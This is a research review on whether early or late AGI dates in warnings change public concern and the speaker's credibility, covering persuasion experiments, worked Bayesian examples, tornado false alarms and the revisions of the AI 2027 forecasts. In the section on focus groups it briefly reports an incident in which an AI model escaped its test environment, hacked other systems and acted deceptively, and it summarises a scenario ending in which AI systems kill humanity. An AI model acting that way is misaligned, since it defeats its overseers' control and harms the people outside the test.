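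Trippenbach and colleagues' results fit the second reading a little better. Inequality and harm to mental health are already problems, yet messages about them scored poorly, so describing a current harm isn't enough to make a message score well. Weapons of mass destruction and existential risk both involve mass death that AI has not yet caused, but messages about the weapons scored higher. People have seen such weapons in films and history lessons, and Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about global security also raised the score. Nearness could still be one influence among several.

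They also looked at Google searches. The May 2023 statement by AI scientists and executives on extinction risk produced a small peak in searches for "AI extinction", but search interest in "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when it rose along with news coverage of a 16-year-old's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. The suicide was recent, but it also involved a named boy, a grieving family and a lawsuit, so the search data have the same confound as the messages.

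Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. Only the second directly concerns timelines, and it offers little reason to use an early date. They argue that *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, feels unrealistic to readers who have no intuition for exponential growth. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that any of the three reasons applies to AI.

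Campaigners may be able to combine present and future harms in one argument. In the focus groups described in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the argument that worked began with current problems and ended with future catastrophe.

### How to separate the date from the harm

A crossed design would pair each of two harms with each of two dates and show each of the four resulting messages to a different group of people. The average worry scores below, on a scale from 1 to 7, are invented to show what each interpretation predicts.

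| Message | If only nearness matters | If only the kind of harm matters |
|---|---|---|
| Most workers replaced in 2029 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Most workers replaced in 2059 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Loss of control over AI in 2029 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Loss of control over AI in 2059 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Existing tests roughly compare the first row with the last. Both readings predict the same 0.4-point gap between those rows, so finding it doesn't show which reading is right. The readings predict opposite results for the middle two rows. If people worry more about loss of control in 2029 than about job losses in 2059, nearness has outweighed the kind of harm.

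The design also uses participants efficiently. With 600 people per group, researchers could compare the 1,200 who read an early date with the 1,200 who read a late one, about as precisely as in a study of the same size that tested only the date. They could then use the same people to compare the two harms.

A test that pairs each of two harms with each of two dates needs harms that could begin at either date. Bias and misinformation, which featured in Hoes and Gilardi's work, would be unsuitable, because a message that AI will begin to spread misinformation in 2059 would be absurd. As in any test of dates, researchers should also ask readers how believable they find each message and when they expect the harm.

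Even this experiment wouldn't show why one kind of harm worries people more, because losing control of AI is both more severe and less familiar than losing a job. To test concreteness, researchers could write two versions of the loss-of-control message with the same date and number of deaths. One would describe AI agents that disable a region's hospitals and ignore commands to stop, and the other would attribute the deaths only to a loss of human control. To compare effects on policy support, researchers should end every message with the same request, such as a call for independent safety tests, and check that readers understand how the tests would help. Participants in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, because many thought it was up to them to retrain.

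## When an early date is disbelieved

A reader who finds an early date hard to believe may keep their own forecast and decide that the warning's writer is careless or self-interested. That would lower source credibility, which is how much an audience trusts whoever makes a claim.

### How large a gap still changes opinions

According to cognitive dissonance theory, disagreeing with a credible person is uncomfortable, and people relieve the discomfort by changing their mind or by thinking less of that person. *Communicator credibility and communication discrepancy as determinants of opinion change* (Aronson, Turner and Carlsmith, 1963) tested when each happens. Participants ranked stanzas of obscure poetry and then read a more favourable opinion of a stanza they had ranked low. Some believed the opinion came from the poet T. S. Eliot, and others from a student at a teachers' college. When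 they believed it was Eliot's, participants changed their minds more the further the opinion was from their own. When they believed it was the student's, they changed their minds most when the gap was moderate and less when it was large.

In 1966 Stephen Bochner and Chester Insko ran a similar experiment on opinions about a number, which makes it a closer parallel to a date. Most of their participants thought that people need about eight hours of sleep a night. Each read an essay recommending between zero and eight hours, attributed to either a Nobel Prize-winning physiologist or the director of a YMCA. The essay changed opinions most when it recommended one hour under the physiologist's name or three hours under the director's.

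Even the YMCA director, who had no special expertise, had the most influence when his figure for sleep was five hours below what people believed. This is some evidence against the view that audiences simply dismiss a surprising date. But the experiment shows how far people changed their views on sleep, not whether they would have believed the director about anything else afterwards. That matters because someone warning about AI usually asks readers to accept several claims.

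The turning point doesn't appear in every experiment either. In at least one later test, people moved a constant fraction of the way towards the message's position, whatever they thought of its source. If that were generally true, an earlier date would always move people more. Somebody who expects AI in 2060 and moves a tenth of the way would shift by 1 year after reading "2050" and by 3.4 years after reading "2026".

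### A worked example with two dates

A simple model shows how doubt about the source could make a late date more worrying than an early one. It follows a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, which *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) sets out and tests. The numbers here are invented.

Suppose a speaker is either reliable or unreliable. A reliable speaker asserts a claim only if it is true. An unreliable one asserts it half the time, whether or not it is true. In early 2024, a listener thinks there is a 60% chance that the speaker is reliable. The probability of hearing the claim is then

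if the claim is true: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

if the claim is false: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

The speaker says that AI will replace most workers by 2026, which the listener had thought 5% likely. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, divides the probability of hearing a true claim by the probability of hearing the claim at all:

belief in the claim = (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 17%

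A reliable speaker would have made the claim only if it were true, so the same rule gives

trust in the speaker = (0.6 × 0.05) / 0.23 = 0.03 / 0.23 ≈ 13%

Now suppose the speaker says "by 2060" instead, which the listener had thought 40% likely:

belief in the claim = (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 73%

trust in the speaker = (0.6 × 0.4) / 0.44 = 0.24 / 0.44 ≈ 55%

If concern is proportional to belief, the late date produces about 4.2 times as much concern (0.727 / 0.174). The early date can make up for this only if the same harm worries the listener more than 4.2 times as much when it is near. The discounting formula with k = 0.1 gives a factor of about 3.8 for these dates, so the late date would still produce slightly more concern.

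The comparison is slightly biased against the early date, because "by 2060" includes 2026. After the early claim, the listener puts 17% on arrival by 2026 and 30% on arrival between then and 2060. After the late claim, the figures are 9% and 64%. If every arrival after 2026 counts as equally distant, the factor required for the early date is 4.0 instead of 4.2.

The loss of trust also affects how much the listener believes the speaker's next claim. Suppose the speaker gives the date and then adds that nobody knows how to control such systems, which the listener had thought 50% likely and unrelated to the date. The last column shows how likely the listener thinks this claim is after hearing both. Without the date, the figure would be 80%.

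| Belief in the date before hearing it | Belief in the date afterwards | Trust in the speaker afterwards | Belief in the claim about control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 13% | 57% |
| 20% | 50% | 38% | 69% |
| 40% | 73% | 55% | 77% |
| 60% | 86% | 64% | 82% |

Listeners trust a speaker less after hearing a date they had thought less than 50% likely, and more after hearing one they had thought more likely than that. A disbelieved early date therefore removes most of the persuasive force of the speaker's claim about control.

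Whether "2026" is a bad date depends on the audience. A listener who already thought it 20% likely would end up at 50%, and nearness would then need to multiply concern by only about 1.5 to match the effect of the late date on a listener who had thought that date 40% likely. Initial trust matters just as much. If the listener had been 90% sure the speaker was reliable, the claim about 2026 would have raised belief from 5% to 50%, and trust would have fallen to 47%.

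The model also reproduces the turning point in the classic experiments, beyond which more surprising claims shift belief less. With 60% trust, the largest shift is from 33% to 67%. With 90% trust, it is from 19% to 81%, so a more trusted speaker can make more surprising claims before the effect starts to shrink.

Menon and Zhang suggest that the late date's greater credibility explains their 2060 result. This explanation is untested, but the example also shows that it is at least coherent.

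### Whether people judge speakers this way

Collins and colleagues tested the model's main assumption, that people use what somebody says to judge how reliable that person is. In one experiment, 131 people, recruited mostly through email lists at Lund University in Sweden, rated the reliability of described speakers from 0 to 10, then rated each speaker again after reading a claim. For a severe cough, for example, a nurse might recommend drinking plenty of fluids, which is expected, or taking Valium, which is not. Unexpected claims lowered the ratings by 1.12 points on average and expected ones raised them by 0.45.

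A repeat with 79 people recruited online found a similar rise after expected claims (0.51), but unexpected claims lowered the ratings by only 0.20 points, with a 95% interval from −0.64 to 0.22. The drop may have been smaller because the claims surprised the new participants less. A separate group from the same online pool rated the unexpected claims 4.31 out of 10 for convincingness before hearing who made them, compared with 2.96 in the Swedish study. In the model, a claim that seems almost as likely to be true as false should hardly affect trust.

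The last experiment, with 416 people, is the most relevant to warnings that combine a date with other claims. Participants read that a speaker had made an expected or unexpected claim, then rated a second claim by the same speaker on a topic they knew nothing about, such as whether a new medicine prevents heart attacks. The experiment did not mention reliability. Participants found the second claim 0.64 points less convincing when the first was unexpected (95% interval 0.24 to 1.05), a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations.

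That is good evidence that a surprising claim can make people doubt the speaker's next one. The effect may not be the same size for claims about AI, because participants had little information beyond a one-line description of an invented speaker, while many people already have firm opinions about Elon Musk.

In the same series of experiments, people sometimes treated a distrusted speaker's claim as evidence for the opposite. When a speaker with low credibility endorsed a claim, belief in it fell by 0.72 points in the Swedish sample and 1.73 in the online one. The Bovens and Hartmann model can't produce this drop because its unreliable speakers are uninformative. If unreliable speakers instead assert 70% of false claims and 30% of true ones, hearing a claim lowers belief in it when the listener's initial trust is below about 29%. An AI company's prediction could make such a listener more confident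 that nothing will happen.

### What the example leaves out

The speaker in the example asserts that AI will arrive by a date, but careful forecasters give probabilities. The expert panel's median forecast, for instance, amounts to roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. A listener who puts that chance at 5% disagrees with the panel by 15 percentage points, but disagrees much more with someone who simply announces AGI by 2039. A speaker can therefore mention an early date without staking their credibility on it, provided the audience remembers the probability as well as the date.

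The model also leaves out the reasons a speaker might give. The speaker's word is the only evidence in it, whereas a real warning can describe what AI systems did last month, which a reader can check without trusting the writer.

The model also leaves out other speakers. Suppose a second, equally trusted person who formed their views independently also says that AI will replace most workers by 2026. The listener's belief then rises to 46%, and trust in each speaker is 34%, compared with 13% when only one had spoken. The increases would be smaller if the speakers were two executives whose companies compete for the same investors, because the listener may suspect that they share a motive.

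The example also stops at the moment the listener hears the claim, before anybody can find out whether the date was right.

### Expert figures about AI and jobs

People revise their beliefs about AI at least a little when they read a surprising expert figure. *Expecting Job Replacement by GenAI* (Aoki, Park and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, surveyed full-time employees in the United States and Japan in May and June 2024. The researchers randomly told respondents that a "well-known study" estimated that generative AI could replace either 14% or 47% of current jobs "in the future". Respondents gave their own estimates for one, five and ten years ahead before and after reading this. The main analysis covers 2,399 Americans and 1,726 Japanese.

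Before reading the figure, the median respondent expected AI to replace 10% of jobs within one year, 20% within five and 30% within ten. The table shows how much the figure changed the one-year and ten-year estimates. The last row estimates the gap that reading 47 rather than 14 created between people who had started with the same belief. It is the row above multiplied by 33, the difference between the two figures.

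| | US, 1 year | US, 10 years | Japan, 1 year | Japan, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents who kept their estimate | about 55% | 46% | about 70% | 59% |
| Average movement per point of gap between estimate and figure | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Implied difference between the 47% and 14% groups | 0.7 points | 2.3 points | 1.0 point | 3.6 points |

These revisions are small. About 20% of Americans and 10% of Japanese moved their one-year estimate away from the expert figure. Some of them may have distrusted the study, but others may simply have given a slightly different answer the second time.

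People revised their beliefs about the near future least, as one would expect if they resist claims of imminent change. But the statement gave no date, so Aoki and colleagues suggest that respondents may have understood it as a long-term estimate that had little to do with next year. The researchers also suggest that people rely more on experts when they are unsure themselves, and the US results support this. Americans who weren't confident in their ten-year estimate moved an average of 0.15 points per point of gap, compared with 0.05 among those who were.

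The researchers left out the name of the study because trust in any named source would vary from person to person. The result is a useful baseline for how people react to an anonymous expert claim, but it can't show how they would react to the same number from a company that sells AI. The researchers also fitted a straight line to the relation between the gap and the revision, so these estimates can't show a turning point like the one in the sleep experiment.

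### Warnings from company leaders and a real incident

The research firm Engagious encountered the problem of credibility when it tested a script about AI risk in focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. Participants took dial tests, turning a dial to show how they felt about each part of the script as they heard it.

In July the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. That is a little surprising, because people usually trust a speaker more for taking an unexpected position. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002) give the example of a politician who tells an audience something that could lose votes, which leads listeners to assume it must be true. An executive who calls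 their own product dangerous ought to gain trust in the same way.

Perhaps conservatives didn't think the warnings went against the companies' interests. Warning that a product could overpower humanity also implies that it is extremely capable, which may appeal to investors. Engagious doesn't report whether participants gave this reason.

For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reported that future risks that had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed real.

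In the terms of the worked example, the incident raised the listener's prior belief before the speaker made the surprising claim. If it raised belief in an early date from 5% to 20%, the same speaker could then bring it to 50% and lose much less trust. But Engagious didn't test dates, and the incident might not raise belief in an early one, because an AI system escaping from a test shows that companies can lose control of their models, not that AI will replace most workers within a few years.

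The study also didn't randomly assign people to the old or new script, so the change can't confidently be attributed to the incident. The August script differed in other ways too. It acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it replaced an unpopular argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing. The groups met weeks apart, and participants in a small focus group influence one another.

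Even so, in July, participants supported all six of the policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a listener who rejects the most alarming part of a warning may still support the policies proposed with it. Participants also doubted many of the claims in a rival script, which promised enormous improvements in health, food production and the economy. They seem to have been sceptical of dramatic predictions about AI in general, including pleasant ones.

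### What makes scientists' claims more believable

Climate researchers often try to make a claim more believable by saying how many scientists agree with it. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* gave such messages to 10,527 people. Learning that scientists agree on human-caused climate change corrected people's estimates of the consensus by about half a standard deviation, but changed their own beliefs about the climate by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations. The message had a larger effect on people who trusted climate scientists less. Adding that scientists agree climate change is a crisis made no difference.

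Agreement among experts can also change what people think of them. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, asked Americans to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed, and to rate the scientists' skill and bias at each level. On average, people who imagined more agreement believed more strongly in human-caused climate change and thought the scientists who accepted it were both more skilled and more biased. For about a quarter of participants, more agreement tended to lower belief in human-caused climate change.

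They also report that 54% of participants believed less in climate change at 99% expert agreement than at 97%. The two levels are so close that random variation alone could lower about half of the answers, so the result may not reflect suspicion of experts who agree too much.

Somebody who predicts advanced AI by 2029 can't honestly claim a consensus, because experts' forecasts are decades apart. Another of Orchinik and colleagues' results may be more useful. A paragraph on the long history and foundations of climate science raised belief in human-caused climate change by 2.4 points out of 100 (95% interval 0.4 to 4.4), although it didn't argue that humans are the cause. A warning about AI could similarly explain how forecasters arrived at a date and how well their method has worked before. The gain would probably be small, and a young field has less of a record to describe.

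### Dire messages and disbelief

Readers may also disbelieve an early date because it is frightening. *Apocalypse Soon* (Feinberg and Willer, 2011) argued that frightening messages about global warming threaten people's belief that the world is just, orderly and stable, and that some people protect this belief by denying the problem. If so, a reader might reject "2029" because it threatens the same belief, even if the speaker seemed competent.

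The Association for Psychological Science's *Global Warming Warnings Can Backfire* describes two experiments. In one, students first answered questions about their politics, their scepticism about global warming and how just they thought the world was. They then read a news article on global warming that ended with warnings for half of them and with possible solutions for the rest. Among students who strongly believed in a just world, the warnings increased scepticism and the solutions reduced it. Students whose belief was weak showed no such pattern.

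The other experiment tried to change the belief in justice itself. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* reports that 45 online participants unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail" or sentences that implied the opposite, then answered questions about climate change. With about 22 people per group, a study can reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.8 standard deviations or more, which is a very large effect to expect from unscrambling a few sentences.

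The original researchers came to share this worry. Both of them and their colleagues called the 2011 studies underpowered and proposed several replications with 6,860 participants in total (Willer, Abeles et al., 2021, *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*).

A much larger experiment on a related question suggests that frightening people doesn't usually cause disbelief. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 messages or exercises, or to a control group that read a literary passage. One message, designed to provoke negative emotions, didn't on average reduce belief in climate change or support for climate policy. It increased willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1 percentage points, more than any other message or exercise.

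Among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate, however, the negative message reduced support for climate policies. This fits the concern that alarming warnings put off the people who most need persuading. The finding is less certain than the averages because Vlasceanu and colleagues had to estimate statistically what most participants had believed beforehand. An exercise designed to make climate change feel closer raised belief by 2.3 points out of 100 on average, and it also worked on people who had doubted climate change.

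The opposite claim, that frightening messages reliably motivate people, also has a replication problem. A 2018 experiment found that a threatening message about climate change made young adults see more risk and intend to do more activism. Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same materials and a similar sample in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, and found neither effect.

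None of these studies varied a date, so they are most relevant to messages that combine an early date with a catastrophe.

For those messages, it matters whether people who disbelieve one claim also start to doubt others. In an experiment reported in *Psychological inoculation against climate doom* (2026), people taught to recognize manipulative "doom" headlines about the climate became more sceptical of those headlines but not of climate news in general. This result is more encouraging than that of the experiment in which a surprising remark made the same speaker's next claim less convincing. But the headlines didn't all come from one speaker, whereas a campaigner publishes a date under their own name, so disbelief in the date may still spread to their other claims.

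## What happens to credibility when a predicted date passes

Anyone can check a forecast for 2027 at the start of 2028, but by the time a forecast for 2060 can be checked, most of its audience will have forgotten who made it. A speaker who gives an early date can therefore lose trust either immediately, if listeners find the date implausible, or later, if they believe it and nothing happens. When campaigners repeat their warnings, people who have seen one date pass may doubt the next.

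Most of the research on this concerns weather, because forecasters issue many warnings and soon find out which were right.

### False alarms in weather warnings

The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. By that definition, 74% of warnings over a recent five-year period were false alarms, according to *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015). Many weather safety professionals fear that people will stop taking shelter after repeated false alarms.

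Casualty records support this fear. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of warnings that were false alarms. They estimated that a tornado would kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more where that share was one standard deviation higher, other things being equal. But the study was observational, and casualty figures don't show who heard a warning or what they did about it.

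Surveys disagree about whether false alarms affect people's behaviour. Trainor and colleagues questioned people within a month of severe weather and found that a county's actual rate of false alarms predicted whether they took protective action. The rate didn't predict how common people thought false alarms were, which is odd, because people are unlikely to lose trust over errors they haven't noticed. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a survey in the southeastern United States, found that the actual rate didn't predict protective action, and that people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

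In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) asked people how much they trusted the weather service. Those who considered its warnings inaccurate trusted it less, and those who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves after a hypothetical warning. But distrust may also lead people to remember more of an agency's mistakes.

An experiment can avoid this problem by controlling how many false alarms each person sees. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, had psychology students decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 of a virtual budget, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. A computer program advised most of the students, and LeClerc varied how likely frost had to be before the program recommended salt. The analysis covered 354 students. In the table,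 the number of missed freezing nights is the 18 nights that froze minus the correct recommendations to salt. A compliance score above 1 means students followed the advice more closely than students without it would have by chance.

| Chance of frost needed for a recommendation | Share of recommendations that were false alarms | Freezing nights missed | Trust (1–6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
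| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Trust was 0.43 points higher, or about 0.45 standard deviations, at the lowest rate of false alarms than at the highest. That is close to a medium effect from a fairly small difference in the share of false alarms. Students who saw the fewest false alarms trusted the advice most but followed it least, perhaps because 11 freezing nights had come without a warning.

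Telling students the chance of frost along with the advice raised average trust from 2.49 to 2.74 and improved their decisions. The published version, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), reports that slightly reducing false alarms had no significant effect on compliance or decisions, while adding a probability improved both. A summary of the wider research, Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026), concludes that false alarms generally don't make people less likely to respond, as long as they understand the basis for the warning.

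People may be less tolerant of false alarms from AI forecasters than from tornado forecasters. When about a quarter of tornado warnings come true, people have regular reminders of why the warnings exist. The first AGI can arrive only once, so anyone who keeps predicting it within a few years will have a record of only false alarms until it does.

### The dispute over "12 years"

In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, reported that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. In news headlines, the early end of that range became a 12-year deadline for avoiding catastrophe, and activists adopted it.

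Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) warned in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* that the 2030 deadline could provoke "cynical, cry-wolf responses" and damage the credibility of climate science if the expected disaster didn't happen. They argued that climate damage is more likely to build up gradually than to arrive suddenly in 2030. They also thought politicians might try to extend the deadline, for example by cooling the planet with solar geoengineering, instead of cutting emissions.

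Critics of the 12-year climate deadline acknowledged that it may have increased people's sense of urgency, and pointed to the youth climate movement. Wagner (2019), in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, defended the deadline on similar grounds, calling it "both entirely wrong, and oh so right". He noted that to a parent, 12 years is very soon.

Asayama and colleagues' warning about credibility is an argument, not an experimental result. The climate experiments that varied the date, such as the one with students in Perth, didn't test how people react after a date has passed. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) looks back at a deadline that has now passed. In a 2017 essay in *Nature*, seven prominent figures in climate policy gave the world three years to get on track. They wrote that the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable"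 if emissions didn't start falling after 2020.

The *Nature* essay set a deadline for action, not a date for a disaster, so life continuing as normal in 2021 didn't prove it wrong. Many readers probably miss that distinction. A campaigner who says governments must regulate AI by 2028 could likewise be misread as predicting that something will happen that year.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known recent AI forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published in April 2025. In it, AI systems learn to code autonomously in 2027 and then build smarter and smarter versions of themselves. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* describes one possible ending, in which the systems kill all humans by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that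 US Vice President JD Vance read the scenario.

The case shows how people react when forecasters change a date before it arrives. Nobody can say yet whether the forecast failed, because 2027 hasn't started.

When they published the scenario, its two main forecasters didn't think AGI by the end of 2027 was more likely than not. In *AI 2027*'s terms, AGI is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, list the dates by which two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, gave AGI a 50% chance:

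| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The title of *AI 2027* matched Kokotajlo's median forecast in January 2024, when the group began the first draft, but his median had moved to 2028 by publication. The group's "modal" prediction, the single most likely year, was earlier than its medians. A modal year can still be improbable. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less has 2027 as their modal year, but thinks it is 80% likely to be wrong.

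In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the group had postponed its forecast. A *Guardian* headline read "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The *Irish Examiner* wrote that the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027". Lifland and colleagues objected that some articles implied they had been confident about 2027, and that several compared the old modal year with a new median. If "2028" means the middle of 2028, as they assume, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved about two and a half years since publication, and Lifland's had moved three and a half.

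The newspapers were only partly to blame. Lifland and colleagues admit that they hadn't reported their old medians very prominently, and they have since added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the scenario's foreword. Lifland also moved his median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because the group had corrected mistakes in its forecasting model.

The dates then moved earlier again. In April's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder, their term for the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

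By August the group's dates were slightly earlier still. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI was advancing at 70% to 90% of the speed in the scenario. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. They thought the scenario had been accurate about coding automation in early 2026 and about how far Chinese models would trail American ones. It was wrong that China's government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026. Their biggest error was about public attention to AI, although they suspected they had chosen a poor measure of it. They had published no newer timelines update by late November.

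The August update also makes a missed date harder to interpret. The group's forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, government intervention to slow it down. That is reasonable for a forecast of technology, but if AGI comes late, people may disagree about whether the forecasters were wrong or regulation slowed it down. In July the group published *AI 2040*, which calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040. If governments followed that advice, the earlier predictions would fail as a result. A comment on the essay *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* notes that a warning that leads people to prevent a disaster can look like a false alarm afterwards.

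The group doesn't seem to have lost access to the press or politicians after the revisions. It gave *AI 2040* to Axios first, and Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's blog. But senators may invite a witness they don't entirely believe, and readers of the January headlines may have concluded that the whole scenario was wrong. To find out, someone would have had to survey the same people before and after the news.

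### Forecasts that were too early and too late

Sceptics could point to many failed AI predictions before *AI 2027*. The effective altruism movement has done much to promote concern about AI, but *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (Trötzmüller, 2022) reports interviews with 22 members who doubted the danger or thought the movement exaggerated it. Some cited past predictions. One, a translator, said people had predicted for decades that machines would take over translation, yet the translator still had to fix the machines' errors. Trötzmüller didn't count how many interviewees gave each reason, and people who volunteer to explain their doubts aren't typical of the public.

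Many recent forecasts about what AI can do have underestimated progress. In July 2022 Lifland wrote that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU", which are tests of competition mathematics and of exam questions in many subjects. The public's forecasts of software task length in the LEAP survey were also too slow. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* was more accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged that it could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years, though the blog's author helped write *AI 2027* and isn't a neutral judge.

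Both records can be accurate, because AI can pass an exam years earlier than predicted and still be unable to replace a translator. But the forecasts that proved too slow do weaken the argument that the next prediction of an early date must be wrong because previous ones were.

People also seem more likely to notice when a predicted date was too early than when it was too late. Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland's median for AGI moved 29 years earlier, from 2060 to 2031. He then postponed it by three and a half years, the kind of change that made headlines. Revising a forecast from 2060 to 2031 is a much larger change than postponing it from 2027 to 2030, but it doesn't leave people remembering a date when a predicted disaster failed to occur.

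### Whether to mention dates at all

Some people who worry about AI think campaigners should talk about danger and preparation and leave out dates. They argue that the need for safety tests doesn't depend on whether AGI arrives in 2029 or 2045, so campaigners have no reason to base their argument on a date that may soon prove wrong. They also worry that telling investors AI is close will encourage them to put more money into building it.

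One argument for stating a sincere forecast is that leaving it out can mislead people. Suppose someone who expects AGI by 2028 tells a minister only that it could be dangerous one day. The minister assumes this means 2060 and leaves the creation of a testing body to the next parliament. If the body takes three years to set up, it will open too late. If the minister later learns what the speaker really expected, the speaker may lose more trust than if they had given the forecast and been wrong.

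Forecasters who give no date risk being dismissed even if AGI comes late. In the discussion of the essay on crying wolf, one commenter suggests that giving no timetable is the safest way to stay credible, because then nobody can prove the forecaster wrong. Another replies that people would regard such a forecaster as useless. The reply seems right about the minority of people who keep track of forecasts.

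The essay argues that a good warner should often turn out to be wrong. If losing a flock would be a hundred times as bad as responding to an alarm, preventing one attack is worth up to 99 false alarms. A commenter points out that for the neighbours who respond, an attack might be only ten times as bad as an alarm, so they would reasonably stop coming long before the shepherd stopped shouting. A campaigner who thinks AI could kill everyone and a worker whose wages would be lower if AI were slowed might disagree for the same reason, even if they accepted the same probabilities.

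Much of this dispute is about emphasis. A speaker can start with the danger and the proposed safety tests, then give a date with its probability. Lifland and colleagues come close to this by writing that AGI "might be built soon" and that people should therefore prepare for that possibility. How much credibility a speaker loses after a missed date depends on how they worded the prediction.

### A year, a probability or a range

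The table compares three ways to state an early forecast. The numbers are invented.

| Wording | If there is no AGI by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|
| "AGI will arrive in 2027" | The forecast was wrong |
| "There is a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027" | The more likely outcome happened, so this is weak evidence against the forecaster |
| "AGI will probably arrive between 2027 and 2045" | The forecast is still open, and nobody can count it as a miss until the end of 2045 |

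A short calculation shows how much trust a miss should cost. Suppose a listener is 60% sure that a speaker is a sound forecaster, whose stated probabilities are correct. Otherwise the speaker is an alarmist, whose predictions come true 2% of the time whatever probability they state. If the speaker gives a 20% chance and nothing happens, Bayes' rule gives

trust after a miss = (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.98) ≈ 55%

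| Stated chance | Trust if it doesn't happen | Trust if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59% | 79% |
| 20% | 55% | 94% |
| 50% | 43% | 97% |
| 90% | 13% | 99% |

A speaker who gives an event a 20% chance loses 5 points of trust if it doesn't happen and gains 34 if it does. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* similarly argues that people shouldn't dismiss someone because one unlikely danger didn't appear. But small losses add up. Trust would fall to 35% after five independent 20% warnings that all came to nothing, so stating a probability can't excuse an unlimited number of false alarms.

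People may lose more trust in a forecaster after a missed date than Bayes' rule would justify. In ten studies with 5,342 participants, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Crying wolf*, found that people were reluctant to warn about unlikely but severe risks because they expected blame if nothing happened. This expectation had some basis. In one of the studies, judges and lawyers considered a warning less justified if the risk hadn't materialised, although the warner couldn't have known that in advance. When a risk hadn't materialised, people found the warner more trustworthy and less blameworthy if the warner had said how likely it was.

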